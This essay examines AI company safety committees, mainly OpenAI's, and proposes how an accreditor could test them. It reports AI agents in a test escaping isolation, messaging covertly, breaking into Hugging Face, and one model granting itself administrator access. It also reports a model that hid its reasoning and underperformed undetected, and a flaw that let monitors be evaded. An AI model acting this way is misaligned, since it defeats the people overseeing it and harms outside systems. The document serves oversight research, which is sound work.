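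The 737 MAX also looks different alongside the rest of the FAA's record. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General notes that the FAA has historically maintained an excellent safety record, and the agency delegated work to manufacturers for much of that time. Someone who studied delegation in 2016 might have recommended it to other industries. The Boeing emails show how a warning got lost, but not how often authorised employees raised a concern and got the design changed.

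A fairer study would start with the warnings instead of the disasters. ONR receives notice whenever an operator intends to reject its own committee's advice. Researchers could collect these notices, count how often the operator went ahead anyway, and track what happened at each site, including the many that had no accident.

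## Cases from AI companies

Unlike operators of British nuclear sites, AI companies do not notify any authority when they intend to reject their safety committees' advice, so the public knows about these committees mainly through company announcements, leaks and lawsuits. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is the best documented, partly because its chair has testified about it under oath.

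### Two early boards

In March 2019, Google announced an eight-person outside council to advise it on AI ethics. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it. Google alone had chosen the members and could close the council, so nobody outside the company was in a position to defend it.

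OpenAI and Microsoft, its biggest investor, later set up a stronger body, the Deployment Safety Board, to approve their most advanced models before release. In 2022, Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 on some Bing users in India without the board's approval. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified about this in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports her view that the model itself posed no huge risk, but that OpenAI needed reliable safety processes before its technology became more powerful. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, she also agreed that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's own company.

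Musk's lawyer also alleged that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. An expert witness on nonprofit governance said a board could not accept such conduct, according to Piedmont Exedra. He was answering a hypothetical question, so his testimony is not evidence of whether it happened.

If these accounts are right, the failure in both cases was that nobody asked the reviewers for a decision. An inspector could find missed reviews like these by comparing a company's list of launches, including small trials in one country, with the committee's list of approvals.

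### How OpenAI's committee got its powers

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024. Its first members were four directors, including chief executive Sam Altman, and five senior employees, according to OpenAI (2024). Six of the nine therefore worked for the company, and Altman would help examine his own decisions. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board.

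That September, the SSC became an independent committee of directors, as OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) describes. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Together with the full board, the committee could now delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

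The board could still have taken this power back whenever it liked. That became harder in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. OpenAI had started as a charity, so the attorneys general of California and Delaware could have tried to block the change. They let it go ahead in return for 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers at two advocacy groups critical of the restructuring, sets out the terms. These matter most for the committee:

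- The SSC belongs to the nonprofit's board and oversees safety and security in the company's development and deployment of models. It has a contractual right of approval over the company's actions in this area.
- It can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release.
- Its chair may not sit on the company's board but may observe that board's meetings.
- On safety and security matters, the company's directors must consider only the mission and not the shareholders' financial interests.
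- The company must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge.
- Leaders of the company and the nonprofit must meet the attorneys general's staff regularly, and the attorneys general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense.

This arrangement is closer to an accredited committee than anything in the White House accord. Management can't remove the committee's veto by editing a safety policy, and two public officials can go to court if the company ignores it. But the attorneys general have published no standard for a good committee, don't routinely inspect this one as far as anyone knows, and have no certificate to withdraw. Their main threat is a lawsuit, which is slow and usually comes after harm has occurred.

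The approval right covers "actions relating to safety and security," which might mean every training run or only the release of a finished model. As of September 2026, OpenAI had published neither the contract nor the board resolution that defines the committee's authority.

### Full-time advisers, part-time deciders

The Safety Advisory Group, the staff panel that advises OpenAI's leadership, does most of the detailed work. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the group's members serve one-year terms, and leadership picks the chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. Leadership can act without the group's participation, because the framework says the group has no power to "filibuster".

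The SSC oversees this process, and since 2025 it has been able to stop a release itself. This gives a veto to part-time directors who depend on the company for information, but not to the people who study the models full-time.

The committee's four members also have a wide remit. Kolter told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by Fortune (2025), that the committee was concerned with much more than existential threats to humanity, with subjects ranging from help with weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that harm their users' mental health. The members have other jobs and can't examine all of that closely, so choosing which questions to ask may be their most important decision.

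### Two requests for a delay

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in the Musk trial in May 2026. He said the SSC had formally requested a delay twice, and that on many other occasions it had delayed the model by asking for more information before its final review. He also said the company hadn't pushed back.

Sworn testimony is better evidence than a company blog post, and it shows that the committee has acted at least some of the time. But the delays are hard to interpret without knowing how many models the committee reviewed. Two formal delays would be a third of the total if it reviewed six major releases between September 2024 and the trial, but 5% if it reviewed 40 models and updates. Nobody outside the company knows which models were delayed, how long the delays lasted, or what the company changed in the meantime.

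Management may not have pushed back because it respects the committee, or because the committee asked only for delays that were easy to accept. Accepting a two-day delay to finish a test is much weaker evidence of the committee's independence than accepting a two-month delay during a race with Google would be.

### What the committee knew before the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into computer systems. The agents were supposed to work separately, without open access to the internet, but they found ways to exchange messages, got online and broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to the test. They also got into parts of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

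When OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the break-in on 21 July, it reported that it was regularly briefing the SSC on new restrictions on its research systems and their effects, and that the committee was overseeing the investigation. A week later, the company promised to go through the completed review with the SSC and the Safety Advisory Group. Whether the SSC had heard about the earlier warning signs isn't public.

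OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team noticed agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who responded to a security incident in early July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. According to Not For Private Gain, on 27 June employees had also linked suspicious activity to OpenAI's tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". OpenAI patched the affected server and resumed the tests within days.

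A reporting deadline helps only if the warnings have already reached the person who reports. If OpenAI had been under a rule like AAHRPP's 48-hour deadline for reporting bad news, the committee would have heard by 7 July about the security incident OpenAI opened on 5 July. That was four days before agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers, which was early enough to stop the tests. But the report would probably have described a crashed server and some exposed passwords, because the people writing it didn't know about the message board.

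The committee's formal powers also fit the problem poorly. OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage, so the committee had no launch to halt. Its approval right might cover a decision to resume an internal test, but only if the unpublished contract defines that right broadly.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI also had not been running its monitoring on the model. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, explained that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. A committee that relied on OpenAI's estimate of the model's abilities would have underestimated them too.

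### The release of Astra

While OpenAI was investigating the break-in, it was preparing to release a more capable model, GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, it decided that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber ability in its framework. A model at this level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

If a model reaches the Critical level, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards for it. The framework didn't specify any such safeguards, and OpenAI had written that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level.

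OpenAI paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also extended its monitoring to far more of its internal work, which took roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. Smaller-scale training continued, and the large run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, two days before the release.

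It is debatable whether this broke the framework. Critics object that OpenAI should have had the safeguards for Astra ready instead of improvising them, and a strict reader would add that "halt" doesn't mean "continue on a smaller scale". OpenAI could reply that it had only suspected a Critical rating in August, and that it had specified, tested and published its safeguards by the time it confirmed the rating. An internal safety committee ought to settle this kind of dispute in writing before a release, but OpenAI didn't mention the SSC in its posts about the pause, the restart and the launch. The SSC had the power to stop Astra, so presumably it approved the release or decided not to intervene.

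It also had to weigh a difficult trade-off. Astra behaved much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in several safety tests. In one simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol targeted the surrounding security systems in 56% of trials, while Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra was harder to monitor. It was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and it could deliberately perform badly without detection when testers told it to.

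The second finding weakens the first a little, because a model that can hide its intentions could also do well on a safety test for the wrong reasons. OpenAI saw the hidden underperformance only after asking for it, and Astra's good results may well be genuine. But a committee that looked only at the summary scores would have approved Astra more confidently than the evidence justified.

OpenAI stated that Astra wasn't involved in the Hugging Face incident. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in a separate test, an internal model from the same family found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to give itself administrator access. This episode also called for questions, and the SSC may have reviewed it in detail before the launch or may never have heard of it.

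The new monitoring system suggests a sensible division of work between staff and a committee. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects its staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. A committee of part-time directors could not react that fast, but it could approve the rule in advance and check afterwards whether staff followed it.

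### The people who inform the committee

The SSC needs people inside OpenAI who look for dangers and feel able to report them. Two disputes in 2026 cast some doubt on whether people there do either.

In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. The team assessed catastrophic risks from new models. OpenAI denied the report and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Both sides could be describing the same reorganisation, in which the team kept its name but lost most of its members, or its members continued the same work elsewhere without the name. An inspector could quickly settle this by asking who wrote the last three risk assessments and who those people report to now.

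Then, in the autumn, OpenAI fired three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They addressed their response to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and a third body, the Mission Advisory Council. In Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they answer several accusations:

- All three deny leaking information to the press about new model designs that would be harder to monitor.
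- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face incident with OpenAI's agreement. He says he tried to follow the rules on sharing information, which OpenAI was still writing at the time.
- Balesni was working with other companies on keeping models monitorable. He says senior leaders supported this and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
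- Wang opened a sensitive email meant for an executive whose inbox she had once used for recruiting. She says this was an accident, that she reported it within minutes, and that she had already asked for her access to be removed.

The accusations concern confidentiality and access to information, and a company that holds dangerous technology has good reason to enforce rules about both. The three don't say OpenAI fired them for raising a safety concern. Their letter can't establish whether the dismissals were fair, because they are describing their own conduct in a dispute with their former employer.

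They also warn more generally that colleagues have become afraid to speak openly, because conduct that seemed normal one month led to dismissal the next. If so, whoever was right in this case, the SSC would hear less from the people who notice problems first, even though its powers hadn't changed. A duty to tell the SSC about dismissals of senior safety staff, like the one Braithwaite suggested for compliance directors, would let it look into cases like this one without relying on a letter from the people dismissed.

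### What the critics wanted

Not For Private Gain published its assessment in early September 2026, just before Astra's release. Its lawyers had campaigned over the restructuring and have an interest in finding fault, but they also credited OpenAI where they could, including for Kolter's two delays.

Their first complaint was that the committee had only part-time members and apparently no staff. The nonprofit had hired its first full-time employees in March 2026, to make grants and run general operations, and it still had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization", although the nonprofit's committee is supposed to be able to overrule the company.

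They also objected that every one of the nonprofit's ten directors except Kolter sat on the company's board. By the critics' count, six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. One of the six, D'Angelo, was on the SSC, and his company is a major OpenAI customer. If we treat the company as the operator, Kolter was the only one of the SSC's four members who could pass the British nuclear regulator's test of independence.

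In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's law and the European code. The critics' third complaint was that this framework is weaker than the Preparedness Framework. It omits the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for judging dangers and safeguards, and applies mainly to models released outside the company. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework too, but breaking it may carry less legal risk than breaking the new one.

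Paul Christiano's appointment to the nonprofit's board and the SSC on 9 September partly addressed this. He helped invent the method of training AI models on human feedback and is one of the best-known researchers on keeping AI under human control. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic, irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and said the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level.

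Someone who writes that on the day he joins is unlikely to approve things just to be agreeable. He also gives the committee a second member who can question the engineers on technical details. OpenAI is obliged to have a second nonprofit director who is not on the company's board by late October 2026, and his appointment meets that obligation if he stays off the company's board. His statement mentions only the nonprofit's board.

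But Christiano has one vote among five, and nobody has published the committee's voting rules. His appointment does not give the committee its own staff. In November, OpenAI decided to let four outside groups work inside the company as assessors. They may give the committee better evidence, provided they report to it as well as to management. Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but outsiders cannot verify most of what his committee does.

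### California goes to court

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

California, one of the two states that negotiated the committee's powers a year earlier, sued almost four months after OpenAI disclosed the incident. The suit shows that at least one of the committee's outside enforcers is willing to act. The state can now demand documents, possibly including the SSC's minutes, and the public may eventually learn what the committee knew in June.

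California's suit makes a publicly known failure more expensive, which management has to consider when deciding whether to override the committee. The suit does much less to raise the chance of detection, because it concerns an incident that Hugging Face had already discovered and disclosed. It could even make hidden problems harder to find if committee members start writing their minutes with possible litigation in mind.

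### Anthropic: outside trustees and an inside officer

No single committee at Anthropic has the SSC's combination of powers. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the most independent body, because its trustees may not hold a financial stake in the company. They can gain the power to elect a majority of Anthropic's directors, but they don't vote on particular models. If the board let management release a model recklessly, the trustees could choose different directors later, but that would not affect the model already in use.

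The trust is also easier to change than OpenAI's arrangement. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders can alter it without the trustees' consent. OpenAI's nonprofit must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before it agrees to certain changes that would weaken its control, which gives them enough time to object.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, has been the Responsible Scaling Officer since October 2024 and shares the deployment decision with the chief executive. He understands the models as well as anyone, which probably makes him good at spotting technical problems. But as a co-founder he has as much reason as almost anyone to want the company to succeed. Neither he nor the chief executive would count as independent under the rules for an IRB or a British nuclear committee.

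Anthropic has gone further in letting outsiders examine its reasoning. In 2025, it asked METR to review a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. METR agreed that the risk was very low but criticised parts of the argument. The following year, Anthropic made risk reports a regular part of its policy and provided for outside review of some of them. Because these reviewers examine why the company thinks a model is safe, their work is closer to checking a committee's judgement than only testing the model would be.

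However, Anthropic published the pilot in October 2025, about five months after releasing Claude Opus 4, the main model it covered. So METR could have embarrassed the company by disagreeing, but couldn't have delayed that release.

Anthropic has held back models at least twice. In 2022, when the trust did not yet exist, it finished an early version of Claude and used it for research before selling it, partly to avoid speeding up competition. In April 2026, it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected cybersecurity partners. The second decision is evidence of caution because it probably cost Anthropic a good deal of revenue. But Anthropic presented both as decisions by the company, and nothing published shows that the trustees or the Responsible Scaling Officer had to overrule someone who wanted to release either model.

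### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind has two internal councils. The Responsibility and Safety Council, led by senior executives, reviews research and products against Google's AI principles. The AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, considers extreme dangers from future systems that match or exceed human abilities. As far as the public knows, no outsider appoints the members of either council or can punish Google for ignoring the councils.

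There is no published case of either council refusing a release. Google has held back systems before. In May 2022, its researchers described an image generator called Imagen but withheld the code and a public demonstration because of possible misuse and social bias. They announced this as their own decision, and the system later became a product.

In March 2025, Google made an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public. It published its first safety document for the model about three weeks later. The internal reviews may have been excellent, but outsiders could not check them until people were already using the model.

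### When the strongest models stay inside

A release veto loses much of its value if a company stops releasing its best models. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

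The report refers to "many" employees without giving a number, and worried staff may be more willing to talk to journalists than satisfied ones. But neither company dismissed the concern. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal did not make it safe.

Anthropic's last point matters for committees because a company can still use a model internally after they refuse to release it. Suppose a committee refuses to release a model because it might break out of its test environment. Management cancels the launch, but has 2,000 copies of the model write code and run experiments inside the company. Management has complied with the committee's decision, but the model now works next to the company's most sensitive systems. The Hugging Face incident began with this kind of internal-only model.

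OpenAI has taken one step towards covering internal use by introducing an alignment evaluation that Astra and similar models must pass before employees can use them. Like a committee, the evaluation can block internal use. In its description of the evaluation, OpenAI doesn't say who can overrule a failed result, so it is unclear whether the evaluation is any more binding than the Safety Advisory Group's advice.

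### Refusals that nobody sees

Companies have little reason to publish a refusal, because doing so would show competitors what they had built, alarm investors, and prompt regulators to ask what else they were developing. They have more reason to announce a delay that makes them look careful, as OpenAI did with Astra. Reviewers' failures tend to become public when somebody gets hurt or hacked. The known cases therefore overrepresent accidents and flattering delays, and leave out most of a committee's ordinary work.

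Outsiders can't tell how strict a company's safety committee is from the number of models it releases. Suppose two companies each train ten models and release eight. At the first, the safety committee refuses two as too dangerous. At the second, the committee approves all ten, but management drops two because they cost too much to run. Outsiders also can't assume that an unreleased model was dangerous, or that a released one had an easy review.

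Comparing the companies' incidents wouldn't quickly show whether the strict committee improves safety either. If it reduced the chance of a serious incident from 10% to 5% per release, the first company would have a 34% chance of at least one incident over its eight releases, compared with 57% for the second. About one time in seven, the company with the strict committee would have an incident and the other would have none.

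A yearly count of approvals, requests for changes, delays, refusals and overrides would help, even without model names. OpenAI's SSC has come closest to providing one, but only because a lawyer questioned its chair in court.

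## What an accreditor would need to check

An accreditor could require a yearly count of a committee's refusals as a condition of accreditation, instead of waiting for a lawsuit to reveal it. The accreditor would still have to check whether the count was accurate and whether the committee could have refused more often.

### Seven things to inspect

| Item | What to inspect | How to test it | What motivates it |
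|---|---|---|---|
| Power to stop training, internal use and release | The charter, and who controls the systems that start a run or launch a model | Have the committee halt a small training run, and time it | OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face |
| Independence of members | Who appoints, removes and pays them, and what shares they hold | Follow the pay and promotion of members who objected to something | Boeing's managers could still retaliate through salaries and furlough rankings |
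| Staff and expertise | Budget, hours per case and technical backgrounds | Send proposals with planted flaws | Many IRB members are overloaded volunteers |
| Speed of incident reports | Security logs and the committee's own incident list | Trace events from the log to the committee | An OpenAI team saw agents using a message board in May, and leaders still didn't know in July |
| Dissent and overrides | Votes, minutes and written objections | Match every launch and new permission to an approval | Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval |
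| Protected routes for employees | Hotline records, confidentiality agreements and dismissals | Survey staff anonymously, and send a test report through the hotline | The Boeing employee who worried about MCAS never told the FAA |
| Whether past decisions proved right | Forecasts written at the time of approval, and later incidents | Compare the two, and have a panel review a random sample again | Nobody has a validated measure of how well IRBs protect people |

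A veto in a charter has little effect if the engineers don't act on it. The few engineers who have permission to start a training run or give a model network access need to know that the committee's orders bind them. A halt order that takes two days to reach them won't stop agents that act within minutes. If a practice halt fails on a cheap run, the committee can't enforce a halt on the company's most expensive run either, though a successful one doesn't prove that management would accept a halt to the expensive run.

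Share ownership is probably the hardest threat to independence to remove. Suppose a committee member holds $5 million in company shares, and refusing a deployment would reduce the company's value by 2%. The member would lose $100,000 on paper if the committee refused. The company could buy out members' shares at a fixed price when they join, which would be expensive but would leave them with no financial stake in the launch.

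To trace incidents, inspectors could pick 30 events that met the reporting threshold from the security logs and record when someone first noticed each one and when the committee learned of it. The slowest cases matter more than the average. For example, a company that reports 28 events within a day but never reports the other two has done worse than one that reports all 30 within three days.

The committee could make its past decisions easier to judge by writing a forecast with each approval, such as a 5% chance that the model exceeds its permissions within 90 days. After 40 such approvals, about two breaches would fit the forecasts. If the forecasts were accurate, eight breaches would occur less than one time in a thousand, so the committee would have been too confident. Refusals are harder to score because nobody sees what the refused model would have done.

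### Why documents are not enough

When hackers broke into the credit-reporting company Equifax in 2017, it had risk registers and written incident policies, but it hadn't patched the known software flaw they used. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* uses the case to show that oversight can look sound on paper while the technical controls fail.

Documents can also be wrong when everyone is honest. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the flaws this exposed: changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, so the monitors became much less likely to check it. METR thought the flaw was far from obvious without specific knowledge of Anthropic's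 infrastructure. A safety committee could have received an honest report that monitoring covered these agents, and an accreditor that asked only for the committee's papers could have read the same report.

### Planted submissions

The most direct test of a committee is to send it a proposal with a flaw planted by the inspectors. The proposal might contain safety test results from an earlier version of the model, or list network access in an appendix but not in the summary. Altered copies of real proposals work better than invented ones, because committee members would notice if a proposal came from an engineering team they had never heard of.

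Committee members should agree when they join to be tested with planted proposals, without knowing when a test will come. One person outside the product teams keeps a sealed list of the planted proposals, so that nobody acts on one if the committee approves it. The inspectors send sound proposals as well as flawed ones, because otherwise a committee could pass by refusing everything.

Suppose a committee catches 17 of 20 planted flaws, a rate of 85%. With so few cases, chance matters a lot. A standard way to measure this is the Wilson interval, where p is the observed rate, n is the number of flaws, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

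(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.85 and n = 20, this gives (0.946 ± 0.184) / 1.192, or about 64% to 95%.

The accreditor can conclude that the committee reads its papers and catches most flaws of this kind, because a committee that usually caught only half of them would score 17 or more about one time in 800. But the accreditor can't tell whether the committee meets a 90% standard, because 90% is well inside the interval. It also can't rank the committee above another that caught 14, since a gap of three could easily be luck. Narrowing the interval to about 79% to 89% would take 200 planted flaws, and sending that many could take so long that the committee's membership might change before the test was finished.

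If the pass mark requires the lower end of the interval to exceed 60%, a committee needs 17 catches, because 16 gives a lower end of 58%. A committee with a true catch rate of 85% would fail that test about one time in three, so a committee that fails should get a second try.

The interval also doesn't distinguish between kinds of flaws. Suppose a model had deliberately underperformed on its tests in only three proposals, and those were the three the committee missed. The interval for the committee's catch rate on that kind of flaw would then run from 0% to 56%. An accreditor should therefore publish which flaws the committee missed as well as how many.

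A committee that stops 85% of planted dangerous proposals may still approve a real one before long. If its true rate is 85% and it faces ten dangerous proposals during its accreditation, it has a 20% chance of stopping all ten. That chance is 1% if the true rate is at the low end of the interval and 60% if it is at the high end. Real dangers may also be harder to spot than planted ones.

The test suits routine decisions best. A committee that handles 200 permission requests a year could review 20 flawed and 20 sound test proposals with 20% more work. Nobody can test a committee with a fake proposal to release a flagship model, because the whole company would know that the model didn't exist.

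### Unannounced visits and repeat checks

The study of hospital inspection weeks is one reason to visit unannounced. Charnock and colleagues list visits at the evaluator's discretion as an option for AI companies. Inspectors would need security clearance, badges and company laptops in advance, because otherwise the company would learn of every visit while arranging their access.

Even a few surprise visits help. If a committee meets weekly and inspectors attend four randomly chosen meetings a year, they have a 34% chance of seeing at least one of any five particular meetings that year. On each visit, they could also collect the papers from meetings they missed, before anyone has had time to tidy them.

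The accreditor also has to check its own inspectors. It could repeat their checks and pay them for accuracy, as in the Gujarat trial, but only on questions of fact. If it paid inspectors for agreeing with a second team about whether a risk was acceptable, they would try to guess the conventional answer.

### Standards that already exist

An accreditor could start from ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard that sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and internal audits through which an organisation manages its use or development of AI. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified under the standard. But a company can meet the standard without a committee that has the power to refuse a release, and the standard doesn't set a level of danger at which the company must stop.

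ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, covers the firms that issue these certificates, including how competent their auditors must be. ISO/IEC 17011 covers the bodies that accredit those firms. An accreditation body must stay impartial, may not sell consulting, and can send its own people to watch a certifier at work. These rules would transfer well to AI inspectors, but there is no standard for the committee itself.

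Two audits can sound alike even when one was far more thorough. *Frontier AI Auditing*, from AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing AI companies, proposes four AI Assurance Levels that would help distinguish them. The lowest covers audits of limited length, and the highest requires continuous checks that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. AVERI proposes the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

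A committee's certificate could state its level in the same way, so readers would know whether the inspectors relied on papers the company chose, picked the records themselves, or had direct access to the logs. A low level would be no disgrace in the first year, but customers and officials should be able to see it.

### What outsiders could see at OpenAI

The best current evidence on access comes from OpenAI's pilots with four outside groups. In September 2026, after Anthropic made a similar promise, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the four groups on 16 November, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the pilots' terms. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished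 model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

| Assessor | Team and time | What it examines | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | At first, selected models, training data, monitoring systems and some researchers |
| METR | Two assessments, the second agreed only in outline | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then its monitors | Versions of the model from that run, with training, test and monitoring records |
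| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | Whether OpenAI's tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | A handful of models, including at least one internal one, and selected tests and records |
| Goodfire | Researchers who study the inner workings of models | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals |

Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than an audit, as Mowshowitz notes, because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An accreditor would have to ask about any acquisition talks before relying on a firm's findings.

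The assessors can publish within limits, and Apollo plans two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this right to explain its working conditions as an essential part of the agreement.

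Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists its terms in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve each person Transluce sends. Transluce can request more access, which OpenAI may decline, and will publish what it requested and what was declined. It may not publish results about internal-only models, which is a serious gap because the public can't test those models. But the SSC gets the full, unredacted report.

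Transluce takes disputes first to a contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the SSC. It can also approach the SSC directly. This is a sensible route for a study of OpenAI's tests, and it gives the SSC evidence that management didn't prepare. It wouldn't work for an accreditor, because the SSC would be ruling on disputes about an inspection of the SSC itself.

The main criticism is that the access falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce says its own access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the groups can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Apollo is one of the two, but if an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts it, Apollo must involve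 OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That rule might well deter an employee with a concern about management from contacting Apollo.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and one of its staff said the access covers some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also says the pilots are part of how it is meeting its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible and is glad the pilots exist, but sees them as a retreat from the September promise.

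In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Apollo had announced four broad areas of study in November, so at the very least the two sides had not settled what the assessment covered. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the agreement.

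An accreditor would need a written scope before it started, and someone other than the company to settle disputes within days. Two weeks of arguing about access would use up a third of a six-week assessment. Charnock and colleagues recommend a useful default, which is that the company provides any relevant information the evaluator requests unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and that it must share that reason.

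METR has already tried a form of company-wide assessment. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), developers shared their most capable internal models and confidential information on how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote each developer a private report before publishing a joint one. It designed the exercise to be repeated periodically rather than with each model release, and that schedule would suit an accreditor too. But the companies decided which confidential information METR could publish. An accreditor should be able to publish at least its findings about a committee's powers without the company's permission.

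### Designing the accreditor

Developers should pay for the accreditor through a levy set by a published formula and paid into a common fund. Money shouldn't be a serious obstacle. A budget the size of INPO's, about $110 million a year, would cost six developers about $18 million each, or 0.06% of sales for a company that sells $30 billion a year. Qualified people are much scarcer, and Charnock and colleagues expect that evaluation groups may have to move staff away from other safety work.

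The accreditor, not the developer, should assign inspectors, choosing them by lot when enough qualify. A developer has a fair interest in keeping out a security risk or a competitor's consultant, so it could object for reasons on a short published list, and every objection would be recorded. Similarly, countries must consent to the individual inspectors that the International Atomic Energy Agency assigns to them.

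Inspectors also need limits on where they work next. Certain senior US bank examiners must wait a year after leaving before they can take paid work from a bank they supervised. For AI, the rule should also cover the inspected company's competitors, since an inspector may learn how the company trains its models.

Companies would tell inspectors less if plaintiffs could obtain the inspection reports. A federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach in this way. A law could keep inspection reports out of private lawsuits but leave the underlying logs and minutes available, so that a company couldn't hide evidence by showing it to an inspector.

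Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that assessments may not amount to much if their findings carry little weight in actual decisions. An accreditor can give its findings weight through penalties that it would really use:

1. It sends a private notice with a deadline for minor faults, such as late minutes.
2. It publishes a notice for serious faults and for every override.
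3. It bars new releases and new permissions for internal models unless a substitute panel approves each one.
4. It withdraws accreditation, and the panel takes over all reviews until the company has a committee that qualifies.

Existing products would keep running at every step, which makes the threat easier to believe.

A private accreditor can't force a company to follow the last two steps. That would require a law against releasing a powerful model, or giving it new permissions inside the company, without a valid approval. It would also require an official with the power to get a court order within days. Charnock and colleagues likewise recommend sending especially serious concerns to a government body once other routes have failed.

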